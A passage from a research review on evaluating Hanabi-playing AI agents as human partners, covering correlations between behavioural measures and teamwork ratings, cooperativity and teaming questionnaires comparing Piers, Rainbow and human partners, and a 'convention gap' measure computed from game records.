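The third group comes from game theory. A move m is strictly dominated if some other legal move m′ earns more whatever the partner does (u(m′, n) > u(m, n) for every reply n). A move is weakly dominant if it earns at least as much as every alternative, whatever the partner does. The researchers count only the current turn's payoff because they think people judge moves over a short horizon. They record how often an agent makes two moves they class as dominated, discarding a card it knows is playable and playing a card it knows is unplayable. They also record how often it makes the weakly dominant move of playing a card it knows is playable.

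Looking only one turn ahead makes the labels easy to apply but sometimes wrong. For example, when FireFlower discards a playable card as a signal, the move counts as a blunder. On the last turn, a misplay doesn't lower the score if the player has lives to spare and no playable card. Training an agent only on its score doesn't discourage these harmless misplays, even if they look odd to a person.

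The table gives the main measurements.

| Agent | Self-play score | Inter-algorithm score | Action entropy | Instantaneous coordination | Discards a known playable card | Plays a known unplayable card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 21.3 | 12.5 | 2.76 | 0.16 | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 2 | 23.4 | 14.8 | 2.82 | 0.27 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.2 | 13.5 | 2.80 | 0.33 | 0.0% | 1.0% |
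| Other-Play | 23.9 | 16.4 | 2.74 | 0.36 | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| SmartBot | 23.3 | 10.4 | 2.73 | 0.37 | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Any-Play | 23.1 | 16.1 | 2.65 | 0.44 | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| HolmesBot | 20.7 | 6.2 | 2.56 | 0.45 | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| RandomBot | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.91 | 0.02 | 4.1% | 0.1% |

### Correlations with the ratings

Siu and colleagues correlated each measure with the teamwork ratings twice, once with all eight agents and once without RandomBot, which is an outlier on many measures.

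| Measure | Correlation with all eight agents | Correlation without RandomBot |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the person who gave the rating | 0.350 | 0.203 |
| Self-play score | 0.447 | 0.168 |
| Intra-algorithm cross-play score (learned agents only) | not applicable | 0.234 |
| Inter-algorithm cross-play score | 0.370 | 0.047 (not significant) |
| Action entropy | −0.086 (not significant) | 0.301 |
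| Action-response entropy | 0.466 | 0.233 |
| Context independence | −0.028 (not significant) | −0.218 |
| Instantaneous coordination (curve) | 0.517 | 0.332 |
| Discarding a known playable card | −0.447 | −0.200 |
| Playing a known unplayable card | 0.332 | 0.058 (not significant) |
| Playing a known playable card | 0.421 | 0.166 |

The right-hand column is more useful. People dislike a partner that plays at random, so almost any measure that sets RandomBot apart from the other agents will correlate well with the ratings in the left-hand column. For example, RandomBot rarely plays cards it knows to be unplayable, but only because it loses its games before it learns much about its cards. This makes it look as if people prefer agents that make more of these plays, which is absurd. The correlation for action entropy changes sign between the columns because RandomBot has the most varied moves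 of all the agents.

Developers have most often used inter-algorithm cross-play as a stand-in for playing with people. Its correlation with people's ratings falls from 0.370 to 0.047 when RandomBot is excluded. Other-Play and Any-Play had the highest cross-play scores but low ratings, which refutes the assumption that people will naturally prefer agents with higher cross-play scores. Allen had made that assumption himself in the paper that introduced Any-Play. Several agents in the pool are variants of SAD, and a related agent may play better with them than with people. The researchers recognise that a different pool could produce a stronger or weaker correlation, and chose not to pick one that suited their results.

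The researchers say they were most surprised by the weak link between people's ratings of an agent and the score they reached with it. Excluding RandomBot, a score 10 points higher goes with a teamwork rating only about 2 points higher. The score explains about 4% of the variation in the ratings. The researchers conclude that an agent's average score with other programs predicts how someone will rate it better than its average score with people does.

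The analysis doesn't quite test that claim. The agent's score with programs is an average over a very large number of games, so it contains almost no luck. The score with people comes from one person's few games, in which an awkward shuffle can lower the score by many points, and this chance variation weakens a correlation. A fair comparison would use each agent's average score with all its human partners, and the researchers already had the data for it. Even with the scores they used, the correlations without RandomBot differ little, at 0.203 for the score with people, 0.168 for self-play and 0.234 for intra-algorithm cross-play, which leaves out the two remaining rule-based agents. With about 400 ratings, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.05.

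### Seven agents and 400 ratings

The paper's p-values match a calculation that treats every rating as independent, with about 480 ratings including RandomBot and a little over 400 excluding it. But each person gave two ratings, and the 2025 correlations, unlike the 2021 analysis, don't adjust for some people rating more generously than others.

A bigger problem is that every measure except the score with people is a property of the agent, so it takes only eight different values, or seven without RandomBot. For example, every rating of SmartBot is paired with the same self-play score, 23.3. Another thousand participants would make each agent's average rating more precise, but would still leave only seven agents for studying how self-play scores relate to ratings. A correlation between the seven average ratings and a measure's seven values has to be above about 0.75 or below about -0.75 to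 reach the usual 0.05 significance level. For intra-algorithm cross-play, which only five agents have, the threshold is about 0.88 in either direction. The paper doesn't report correlations of this kind, so its tiny p-values provide little evidence about whether the same relationships would hold for other agents.

The seven agents are also not fully independent of one another. Three of them are levels of one method, Off-Belief Learning, and the researchers built each level on the one below. On instantaneous coordination, these three are at one end, followed by Other-Play, SmartBot, Any-Play and HolmesBot. Action entropy, action-response entropy and context independence also put the three at one end and the other four in the same order, except that Other-Play and SmartBot tie on context independence. These four measures had some of the strongest correlations with the ratings, but they all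 rank the agents in more or less the same way. Anything else that distinguishes the Off-Belief Learning agents, including something nobody has measured, would have correlated with the ratings about as well.

When the researchers put all the measures into a single regression, the estimates were unstable because the measures were so closely related. They went back to testing one measure at a time.

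Instantaneous coordination has the highest correlation partly because the researchers fitted it with a curve that rises and then falls, rather than a straight line. They expected people to prefer a moderate amount of coordination, because too much attention to the next move leaves little room for longer plans. The curve has three adjustable numbers instead of two, which makes a close fit easier, especially with only seven points along the horizontal axis. Its peak lies among the Off-Belief Learning agents, which would also happen if people liked those agents for some other reason.

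The researchers find only weak to moderate correlations, roughly 0.2 to 0.5, between the measures and people's ratings, and infer that nobody is likely to discover a general-purpose formula for training agents that people like. But these correlations can be low even when a measure predicts agents' average ratings well, because a measure of an agent predicts the same rating for everyone who played with it, and people who met the same agent disagreed a great deal. If the agents' average ratings had a standard deviation of 3 points and the individual ratings had one of 8, a measure that predicted every agent's average perfectly would reach a correlation of only 0.375. Individual opinions are hard to predict from an agent's play, but a developer deciding between two agents mostly needs to know which will have the higher average. Seven agents are too few to say how well any of the measures would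 predict that.

### Blunders and the button

With RandomBot excluded, the regression line falls by about 9 points, a quarter of the scale, for each additional percentage point in how often an agent discards a card it knows is playable. Siu and colleagues write that the 1% increase "causes" this drop.

The seven agents discard playable cards between 0.0% and 0.5% of the time, so the 9-point drop for an increase of one percentage point extends the line to twice the range of the data. Within that range, the line falls by about 4.5 points. RandomBot discards playable cards 4.1% of the time, and the line would put it about 37 points below an agent that never does so, which is more than the whole scale. When the researchers include RandomBot, the slope shrinks to about 2.5 points for each percentage point. The steeper slope therefore mainly reflects how the seven agents happen to differ within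 half a percentage point.

Each additional percentage point of playing known playable cards goes with a rating 1.21 points higher. The researchers note that this gain is much smaller than the drop for bad discards, and suggest that people weigh bad events more heavily than good ones, a well-known psychological bias. But the 9-point drop comes from the regression without RandomBot, and the 1.21-point gain from the one with it. Without RandomBot, the gain is 0.64 points. The ranges also differ: the seven agents play known playable cards between 6.7% and 13.1% of the time, so the line rises by about 4 points over that range, close to the 4.5-point fall for bad discards. The two correlations, −0.200 and 0.166, are also similar in size. People may well mind bad moves more than they value good ones, but these slopes don't show it.

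For the other kind of blunder, playing a card known to be unplayable, the correlation is close to zero. It becomes −0.155 when the researchers also leave out HolmesBot, which loses too early to make many such moves. The p-value is then 0.003, about equal to their corrected threshold of 0.00278. The researchers suggest that Other-Play and Any-Play got low ratings partly because they make this mistake relatively often, but their rate is 1.2%, compared with 1.0% for the well-liked level-2 and level-4 agents.

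The button gives more direct evidence, because people clicked it in response to particular moves. When people clicked after an agent's discard, the discarded card was known to be playable 13% of the time. When they clicked after an agent played a card, the card was known to be unplayable 43% of the time. The researchers take this as strong evidence that people react badly to dominated moves.

The shares should be compared with how common these moves were among all discards and plays in the same games. If the measured frequencies are shares of all moves, a learned agent that plays a card on about a third of its turns, and an unplayable card on 1% of them, makes this mistake in about 3% of its plays. By comparison, 43% of clicks is a very large share, so there is little doubt that people noticed these moves.

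The 13% is weaker evidence. RandomBot discards on perhaps a quarter of its turns and throws away a known playable card on 4.1% of them, which is about one in six of its discards. People probably clicked often in RandomBot's games, and they could have produced a 13% share there by clicking on its discards indiscriminately. The published shares appear to cover all the agents together. The button evidence is therefore stronger for playing unplayable cards and the correlation is stronger for discarding playable ones, so neither kind of blunder has firm support from both.

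Most clicks were on other moves. In 87% of the questionable discards, the card was not known to be playable. Some of these may have been cards the team needed later or cards the person had tried to save with a hint. An agent that never made a dominated move could still confuse its partner many times in a game.

### Using the measures as training rewards

The researchers hope these correlations will help developers train better partners. They propose a reward that combines the score with the information-theoretic and game-theoretic measures, and suggest using the correlation table to help set the weights.

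The slopes in the table can't be used directly as weights. Each comes from a regression on one measure alone, and several measures rank the agents in nearly the same order, so adding the slopes would count the same difference more than once. The paper's joint regression, which would have separated the measures, proved unstable.

Rewarding agents for a measure also changes what it indicates. Among seven competent agents, more varied moves went with higher ratings, perhaps because those agents had more ways to handle a situation. But an agent rewarded for variety could also earn the reward by making pointless moves. RandomBot has the most varied moves of the eight, as measured by action entropy, and the lowest rating. The researchers note that people might prefer a repetitive partner in other work, such as manufacturing. The main text lists instantaneous coordination among the reward ingredients,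 but in an appendix the researchers doubt it would work as a reward, since the best amount probably changes with the task and the strategy.

Penalties for obvious blunders are the most promising part of the proposal, and the case for them doesn't depend on the correlations. In 2021 the researchers had already suggested a filter that stops a learned agent from making such moves. Developers could test the idea by blocking one agent's dominated moves, changing nothing else, and having people play with both versions without knowing which is which. If people rated the filtered version higher, the blunders would probably be the cause of the original's lower rating, which a comparison of eight agents with different habits can't establish.

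## Ratings of computer partners against ratings of human partners

A trust rating of 4 out of 7 for an agent is hard to interpret without knowing how the same people would rate a human stranger after the same few games. The MIT Lincoln Laboratory studies had no human partners, and the developers who included human experts in the 2022 trial compared only scores. A group at the Honda Research Institute Europe and the University of Lübeck has since asked people to rate human and computer partners on matching questionnaires.

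In *More than Task Performance*, Attig, Wollstadt and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring perceived cooperativity and teaming perception as well as the score. They piloted a questionnaire for each with Hanabi, and their preliminary results suggested that people saw rule-based and learned agents differently. The group then refined the questionnaires and used them in a larger experiment with 94 students, described in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*.

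### Two questionnaires

The Perceived Cooperativity Scale covers a partner's behaviour in one episode of working together. It comes from joint activity theory, an account of teamwork by Gary Klein and others, which holds that people who depend on each other in a task need shared knowledge and must be able to predict and redirect one another. Other researchers had derived eight characteristics of a good partner from these ideas, such as making its intentions obvious, being reliable and responding to guidance. The group turned these into 15 statements, including "the agent was dependable" and "the agent made clear what it wanted to achieve". Each begins with "I had the feeling that", because a person can only infer most of these qualities.

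The Teaming Perception Scale measures whether the pair felt like a team. It draws on philosophical work about shared action and on evolutionary theory, in which cooperating means accepting a disadvantage so that someone else benefits. Its nine statements are split evenly into Team ("The agent and I were a team"), Self ("I supported the agent") and Partner ("The agent supported me"). The researchers designed it mainly for feelings that develop over repeated episodes, but consider it usable after a first meeting if the partners depend on each other closely enough.

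People answer both questionnaires on a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree), so there is no neutral answer and the midpoint is 3.5. The version for human partners uses "the person" instead of "the agent".

The researchers dropped one of the 15 cooperativity statements, about whether the partner could realise that the two of them had different approaches to the goal. Answers to it correlated only weakly with answers to the others when the partner was a person or the rule-based agent, and people were not very confident in rating it. Dropping it makes the scale more consistent. But in Hanabi, different approaches to the goal are often different conventions, so the final scale has no statement about whether a partner notices mismatched conventions, which cause much of the trouble between strangers.

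### Piers and a Rainbow agent trained with it

The rule-based partner in the experiment was Piers, which Walton-Rivers, Williams and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating and Modelling Hanabi-Playing Agents*, built in stages. They derived a cautious agent from human play, made its discards more predictable, and then added conditional rules. On each turn, Piers makes the first of these moves that it can:

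1. If the deck has run out and the team has more than one life, play the card most likely to be playable, however poor the odds.
2. Play a card that is certain to be playable.
3. If the team has more than one life, play the likeliest card if its chance of being playable is at least 60%.
4. Give a hint about a useful card in the partner's hand.
5. If fewer than four hint tokens remain, give a hint that shows the partner a card the team can spare.
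6. Discard a card that it knows can't be played.
7. Discard the card it has held longest.

Piers uses the literal content of hints to estimate the chance that a card is playable. If three of the five piles stand at 1 and the partner hints that one of Piers's cards is a 2, that card has a 60% chance of being playable, ignoring the cards Piers can see, so Piers plays it. Intentional also took hints literally, but it never gambled on uncertain cards.

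Piers had the highest average score, 11.9 points, of the 11 agents that Walton-Rivers and colleagues tested in two-player games with seven rule-based partners. One of those partners moves at random and another has deliberate flaws, so this average understates how well Piers plays with a sensible partner.

The learned partner was a Rainbow agent. Bard and colleagues had trained Rainbow by self-play, but this agent learned by playing with Piers. *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents* (Canaan, Gao and colleagues, 2020) studied agents trained this way. Its code, published as *hanabi ad hoc learning*, adds rule-based agents to Rainbow's training so that Rainbow specialises in playing with the ones the researcher chooses.

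Canaan and colleagues found that most of their agents learned to play well only with the partners they had met in training. *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (2020) also reports that Rainbow agents trained with an individual rule-based agent do not achieve good self-play scores. This makes sense, because an agent trained with the rule-based agent Piers learns to make moves that Piers responds to well, and its copy in self-play does not behave like Piers.

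A person doesn't behave like Piers either. Because Piers discards its oldest card when it has nothing better to do, a partner trained with it could learn that a valuable card elsewhere in Piers's hand needs no protection. A person might discard that card. If Piers's hints nearly always point to playable cards, its partner could also learn to play whatever a hint points to, and would then misplay a 5 that a person had hinted at only to keep it from being discarded. These are guesses about what this agent learned, but they show how training with a fixed partner can produce habits that new partners find baffling, even when a person wrote the fixed partner's rules with human play in mind.

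Canaan and colleagues report one exception, a training partner that led Rainbow to play in a much more general way. The choice of training partner can therefore matter a good deal, and people might rate a Rainbow agent trained with Piers differently from one trained with another rule-based agent.

### How people rated the three partners

The students played two games with each partner through a web interface. After the two games with each partner, they filled in both questionnaires. They played with their human partner in one session and with both agents in another. The order of the sessions and of the agents varied, giving four orders. If equal numbers of students followed each order, each partner came second on average, so steady improvement with practice would not favour any partner.

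| Questionnaire | Human partner | Piers | Rainbow trained with Piers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived Cooperativity Scale | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Teaming Perception Scale, all nine statements | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Team statements | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Partner statements | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Self statements | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

As in the 2021 comparison, people rated the rule-based agent, Piers, higher than the learned one, Rainbow, and here the gap was very large. On perceived cooperativity, the effect size (Cohen's d) was 1.22 between Piers and Rainbow, 1.23 between the human partner and Rainbow, and only 0.23 between the human partner and Piers (p = 0.021). These effect sizes are roughly the average difference in ratings divided by the standard deviation of the differences. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 89% of the students rated Piers above Rainbow, and about 59% rated the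 human partner above Piers.

Piers received an average rating of 3.7, while a human partner limited to the same hints received only 4.1. Piers's rating is about three-quarters of the way from Rainbow's to the human partner's. Without the human baseline, 3.7 would suggest a mediocre partner, because it is barely above the midpoint of the scale.

On the Teaming Perception Scale, the effect size was 1.05 between Piers and Rainbow and 1.20 between the human partner and Rainbow. The difference between the human partner and Piers was not significant (t(93) = 1.94, p ≈ 0.055). The Self statements narrow the differences between the totals, because they hardly changed from one partner to another and people rated their own contribution slightly higher with Piers than with a person. Averaging only the Team and Partner statements nearly doubles the gap between the human partner and Piers, from about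 0.2 to about 0.4 points, so the nonsignificant result is not good evidence that Piers felt as much like a teammate as a person did.

The researchers suspect that the Self statements measured how cooperative people think they are in general. In the Rainbow condition, players who thought the agent was less competent tended to rate their own contribution higher (a correlation of −0.36). Hanabi also leaves players little choice about whether to cooperate. The Self statement about putting aside one's own goals for the agent makes little sense in a game where both players have the same goal. The matching statement about the partner received some of the lowest confidence ratings.

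Individual statements show where Piers fell short of a person.

| The partner... | Human partner | Piers | Rainbow trained with Piers |
|---|---|---|---|
| was predictable | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| made its aims clear | 3.8 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| used information I shared | 4.6 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| was dependable | 4.4 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| could detect difficulties | 4.2 | 3.4 | 2.2 |

The students found Piers as predictable as another person and almost as clear about its aims. The largest gap in ratings, 0.8 points, was for detecting difficulties. Piers has few rules for responding to trouble, and it doesn't change how it plays after a partner misreads one of its hints. A developer could learn more from the ratings of individual statements than from the overall average, though the paper doesn't test those ratings for significance.

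The paper reports no game scores for any of the partners, so readers cannot tell how much of Rainbow's low rating comes from losing. A partner that loses the team's three lives within a few minutes will probably get low ratings for dependability whatever its style. Scores would also have shown how much of what the agent learned with Piers carried over to playing with people.

### When participants learned who their partner was

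The researchers told the students whether their partner was a person or a program only after the two games, before the questionnaires. They argue that this kept the information from affecting how the students experienced the game. It could still affect the ratings, because the students knew which kind of partner they were rating, and the questionnaires again identified the partner as human or artificial.

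The label matters little for comparing Piers with Rainbow, because both were called an "artificial agent". It matters much more for comparing Piers with a person, where the gap was only 0.4 points. People may rate another student more generously than a program, which would make Piers look worse than it seemed during play. Or they may expect less of a program and be pleasantly surprised, which would make it look better. The design can't separate these effects from differences in how the partners played. Using "my partner" in both versions and revealing the partner's identity only after the ratings would have avoided the problem.

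A person's guess about their partner could also have influenced the games. People played with both agents in the same session, so anyone who had just learned that their first partner in that session was a program had some reason to suspect that the next one was too.

The human partners were participants too, so the baseline is a fellow student rather than an expert. That is a sensible comparison for casual play, but in the 2022 trial, scores with a human partner depended heavily on both players' skill, and ratings probably do too. The paper reports the students' average age (23), gender and affinity for technology, but not their experience with Hanabi, so it is unclear how the result relates to the 2021 finding that novices rated a rule-based and a learned agent about the same after their games. Rainbow may simply have been a much worse partner than the Other-Play agent.

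### What the longer questionnaires add

Siu and colleagues analysed single Likert items in 2021 and added up six in 2025. A longer questionnaire is more precise because a person's answer to any one statement depends partly on how they read it. Answers to the cooperativity statements were highly consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of this consistency) between 0.92 and 0.95 in the Hanabi conditions. Alpha rises with the number of statements, however, and 0.93 for 14 statements implies that any two correlate at only about 0.5 on average. If all the statements measure the same impression, each has a reliability of about 0.5. A correlation of 0.5 between the whole scale and some measure of an agent would then fall below 0.4 with a single statement. This may partly explain some of the weak correlations in the earlier studies.

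The researchers tested the cooperativity scale in three studies with a total of 409 people, including users of a chatbot and of an electric-car trip planner. They tested the teaming scale in the Hanabi and chatbot studies. Other researchers can therefore use the same statements to rate very different partners. They can also use them to compare a program directly with a person, which the 2021 and 2025 questionnaires don't allow.

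The two questionnaires may not measure different things. In the Hanabi conditions, the cooperativity scale correlated between 0.76 and 0.83 with the Team statements. After correction for measurement error, the correlation is around 0.9 for the human partner and for Piers. Perceived cooperativity correlated at 0.84 with ratings of a human partner's competence. The researchers acknowledge that answering all these questions one after another tends to inflate the correlations. But after two games, people may have only one overall impression of a partner, so that a student who thinks the partner plays well agrees with most of the statements.

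The researchers used the Hanabi results to validate the scales. They predicted that people would rate the human partner highest, Piers next and Rainbow lowest. The ratings followed this order, which they took as evidence that the scales work. The prediction could have failed, so the test has some value. However, the partners differed so much that a single question about whether the partner was any good would probably have produced the same order. Three partners of similar strength but different styles would be a harder test.

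Neither scale includes a question about whether someone would choose to play with the partner again. In the MIT Lincoln Laboratory studies, participants compared partners directly and said which they preferred, which may be closer to what a developer wants to know. Two games are also very few for a scale meant to measure a growing sense of being a team. The researchers recognise this and recommend longer studies. That sense might grow over many games with a partner that is consistent but unfamiliar.

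The result is weak evidence about learned agents in general, because this Rainbow agent had specialised in one partner. The researchers expected it to do badly with people for that reason. Newer methods aim to avoid this specialisation. Off-Belief Learning agents were among the best rated in 2025, and *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* describes an agent designed to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Repeating the experiment with Piers and one of these agents would show whether a learned partner can come as close to a human one as Piers did.

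## Observation of play and analysis of game records

Scores and questionnaires cover whole games or sets of games, so to find the moves where two partners misread each other, researchers have to watch people play or go through recorded games turn by turn. Sidji, Smith and Rogerson (2023) watched people play for *The Hidden Rules of Hanabi*. Fukushima and colleagues replayed recorded games, including the 2,040 from the 2017 online experiment. They compared how often people's plays failed with how often they would have failed if hints carried only their literal content.

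### What groups of players build for themselves

Sidji, Smith and Rogerson observed three Hanabi groups whose members differed in skill, to explain why people play the game better than AI agents. Earlier accounts had credited theory of mind, the ability to reason about what someone else knows and wants. The researchers found that players also rely on four kinds of practices that aren't in the rulebook: using physical artefacts, coordinating their play, establishing roles and continually negotiating the rules.

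After a few games, a group may have developed many practices that a newcomer would need to learn. A player can turn a card sideways to record a hint about it. One player may end up giving most of the hints while another does most of the discarding. The rules forbid talk about the cards, but the group still has to decide whether players may ask to hear an old hint again and whether a groan counts as talking.

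In a later short paper, Sidji, Smith and Rogerson (2025) analysed cooperation in two board games using distributed cognition, a theory that treats thinking as spread over people, objects and tools. On this view, part of what a Hanabi group knows is in the arrangement of the cards, and a model of one player's reasoning leaves that part out.

The computer partners in the earlier experiments had very little of this. They couldn't discuss what a hint meant, and most of them kept to the same habits whatever their partner did. Students rated Piers well below a human partner at detecting difficulties. The 2023 trial in which people read the agent's rule before playing came closest to negotiation. Cyclone had something like a role, since it handled more of the discarding, but the role came from its training and its partners had no say in it.

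The experiments also kept people from using many of these practices. The 2022 trial disabled chat, for example, so the human experts could not negotiate with their partners either. Beginners in that trial did much better with the programs than with the experts, which doesn't fit the idea that people are generally better partners. People's advantage may depend on a group having had time to settle its habits. Observing three groups is enough to establish that such practices exist, but not to measure how many points each is worth.

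Chen (2023), in *the depth of hanabi*, describes how hanab.live tracks everything a player knows about each card, stores notes and lets players review earlier hints, so memory no longer matters. Chen's games still involved a lot of guessing and rarely ended with a perfect score. In 2020 Chen began to learn the H-Group's written conventions, which remove most of the guesswork. The group, which started in 2016 and plays on the site, agrees on these conventions before a game begins, so its members do in advance much of the negotiating that a group at a table does during play.

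### The literal failure probability

Conventions are hard to count because they exist in the players' heads. Fukushima and colleagues calculate how often a player's cards would be expected to fail if hints had only their literal meaning, and compare this with how often the cards did fail, so they don't have to identify the conventions.

The first quantity is the literal failure probability, written p̂. It is the chance that a card will not fit the piles, given every hint the player has received and every card the player can see. To calculate it, let x be one complete way of assigning identities to the cards in the player's hand that the hints allow. Then

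p̂ = (sum of W(x) over the hands x in which the chosen card would fail) / (sum of W(x) over all possible hands x).

W(x) is the number of ways to deal the hand x from the cards the player can't see. If m copies of a card are unseen and x contains n of them, that card contributes a factor of m × (m − 1) × … × (m − n + 1). For example, if two green 3s are unseen, the factor is 2 × 1 for a hand that contains both and 2 for a hand that contains one.

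In the paper's worked example, the red pile stands at 1 and the blue pile at 3. Hints have shown that one of the player's cards is red or blue and that its number is between 2 and 5. The player can see one copy each of the red 2, red 3, red 4 and blue 3 in the partner's hand and the discard pile. The hints give no information about the player's other cards, which were drawn later, so the calculation leaves those cards out and only counts the unseen copies of each possible card.

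| Colour | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 (playable) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue | 1 | 0 | 2 (playable) | 1 |

The deck has two blue 2s and one is on the pile, which leaves one. One of the two blue 3s is on the pile and the other is in view. Eight copies remain in all, and three are playable, so the card has a 5/8 (62.5%) chance of failing.

The other cards in the hand often matter. If hints have identified another card as the last unseen red 1, the chosen card can't be that red 1. A simpler formula that leaves out such cases would have raised the main result for human pairs by 2 percentage points.

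The convention gap is the average of p̂ over many plays minus the share of those plays that failed. If people play cards like the one in the example eight times and two of the plays fail, the predicted failure rate is 62.5% and the observed rate is 25%, so the gap is +37.5 percentage points. In the earlier example, Ben hints red on the first turn and Ana plays the red card, which has a literal failure probability of 70%. If Ben only ever hints at playable cards, plays like Ana's never fail, and their gap is +70 percentage points.

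### When the gap should be zero

Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games under three conditions.

1. The shuffle is fair.
2. The partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through the literal result, meaning the cards that a hint points out or the card that a play or discard reveals.
3. The player whose plays are counted acts only on what the game has shown them, with no outside information.

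The literal calculation treats every shuffle that fits the record of the game as equally likely. Under the second condition, the partner would have been just as likely to make the same moves with any of those shuffles, so the moves don't favour one over another, and the literal probability is the true probability. The player can't change this by choosing cards cleverly, since the record is all they have to go on and the calculation already uses it.

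Few sensible partners meet the second condition. A partner who hints at playable cards breaks it, because whether they give a hint depends on whether the card is playable. A partner who picks one of Ana's five card positions at random and names that card's colour or number meets it, but one who picks at random among all the legal hints does not. A hand with two colours and three numbers allows five hints, while a hand with five colours and five numbers allows ten. If both hands contain a red card, a red hint is therefore twice as likely with the first hand as with the second, so it gives a little information about the cards it doesn't point to. In simulations this produced gaps of 0.1 to 0.5 points.

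The researchers also simulated 12 combinations of players that meet all three conditions. The gap was −0.01 points over about 2.06 million plays, so the calculation seems to work as proved.

If the shuffle was fair and the player had no outside information, a gap other than zero shows that the partner's choices carried information about the hidden cards beyond their literal content. Despite its name, it does not show that the two players shared a convention. In one simulation, a program that simply plays the hinted card reached a gap of +15.5 with a partner that hints playable cards. A gap of zero can also mean very little, because a player who plays only cards that are certain to succeed has predicted and observed failure rates of zero, however informative the partner is.

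### A baseline from hanab.live

For human pairs, Fukushima and colleagues downloaded the 1,500 most recent standard two-player games on hanab.live, all played between 13 and 21 February 2026. Their software could not replay 25 of them, and another 420 stopped before the game was over. From the 1,055 finished games, they removed 457 that included plays by accounts they recognised as bots. They also removed all plays by 29 other accounts that looked automated. Some of these had timing statistics identical to another account's, and some played nearly all their games with known bots. This left 425 games and 9,017 plays by 155 people.

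The share of bots affects any human baseline taken from the site. If the researchers had removed only the known bots, the gap for human pairs would have been 27.5 instead of 26.2, because the suspicious accounts also follow conventions closely.

The remaining pairs averaged 18.5 points under strict scoring and 20.3 under partial scoring. The strict scores have a standard deviation of 9.6, which implies that the pairs lost roughly a fifth of their games on the third misplay and did very well in the rest. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* reported an average of 17 for human pairs on the site in 2021. The difference is not evidence that people on the site have improved, because it could come from the scoring method, the period or the number of bots.

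Both averages probably overstate how well the players did, because they exclude abandoned games. Excluding them affects the convention gap less, since the gap in abandoned games was +28.5, close to the gap in finished games.

### Human pairs, mixed pairs and pairs of programs

The researchers compared the human pairs with the people who played with Outer, Intentional or Full in the 2017 experiment by Eger and colleagues. They also simulated 4,900 games between seven rule-based agents, including Piers and a version of Outer that differs from the one people played with.

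| Whose plays | Plays | Average literal failure probability | Plays that failed | Convention gap (percentage points) | Plays certain to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pairs | 9,017 | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 | 42.1% |
| People with an AI partner | 15,472 | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 | 35.1% |
| Pairs of rule-based agents | 62,479 | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 | 81.7% |

Human pairs failed about a sixth as often as the literal content of their hints predicted. People with AI partners took somewhat greater risks by that measure and failed four times as often as the human pairs, but still less often than predicted. Resampling the players gives a 95% interval for the gap between predicted and actual failure rates of 24.5 to 27.8 for human pairs and 15.0 to 17.8 for people with AI partners, so chance doesn't explain the difference between the two groups.

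The players differ in other ways, though. The human pairs came from a website where regulars can study shared conventions, and many had probably played together before. The people in the 2017 experiment were new to both their partners and the interface. An experiment that paired the same people with human and AI partners on one platform would probably find a gap smaller than 10 points, but nobody seems to have calculated the gap for such games.

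The programs' average gap of −0.6 comes from one of the seven agents, so it isn't a sign that computers take hints literally. Four agents play only cards that are certain to succeed, so their gap is always zero. Piers and one other agent take risks on about 30% of their plays, and their cards failed at almost exactly the predicted rate. The seventh, Flawed, has deliberate weaknesses and plays any card with at least a 25% chance of success. It failed on 47.1% of its plays, against a prediction of 41.8%. All seven are simple rule-based programs, so the result doesn't extend to learned agents.

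### The same people with three partners

The 2017 games allow a cleaner comparison because Eger and colleagues assigned the AI partner at random. They had reported that people did worst with Outer. Misplays alone can't show whether people took greater risks with Outer or received worse hints from it, but the literal failure probability helps to separate the two.

| AI partner | Literal failure probability of people's plays | People's plays that failed | Convention gap | Plays that failed directly after a hint | Hinted cards that were playable |
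|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 | 7.6% | 57.4% |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 | 8.3% | 59.3% |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 | 30.8% | 43.5% |

People took about the same literal risk with all three partners, but their plays failed about twice as often with Outer as with the other two. They seem to have treated every partner's hints as suggestions to play, which suited Full and Intentional, whose hints were purposeful, but not Outer.

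On average, each of Outer's hints ruled out 39.0% of the remaining possibilities for the person's whole hand, compared with about 36% for the other two agents. Outer's hints also pointed to more cards at once, 1.78 on average compared with 1.52. A measure of the literal information in a hint would therefore rank Outer's hints first, although people lost the most lives with Outer. The same problem arose with the entropy-based agent in the 2019 study.

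The average comparison could mislead if some kinds of people happened to play more with one agent. The researchers therefore also compared each person's own results across agents, using the 106 of 228 participants who met at least two of them. Among people who played at least three games with both partners, all 22 had a larger gap with Full than with Outer, and 20 of 21 had a larger gap with Intentional than with Outer. The average differences were 19.7 and 18.4 points, respectively. Among people who played at least one game with each, they were 16.0 and 18.8. These comparisons rule out stable differences between people, such as skill, as the explanation, but they don't rule out learning, since a person may have met the agents in an order that favoured one of them.

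The data are inconclusive about whether Full or Intentional led to the larger gap. The gap for Full is 3.9 points larger when all plays are weighted equally, but 0.3 points smaller when all people are. Fukushima and colleagues do not rank the two.

The weighting matters because two participants made 53% of all the human plays. The overall gap is +16.4 when every play counts equally, +14.6 when every participant counts equally, and +16.8 when those two are excluded. Without them, Outer still differs from Full by 17.6 points and from Intentional by 14.9. The results about partners therefore do not depend on those two people, although the percentages in the table largely reflect how they played.

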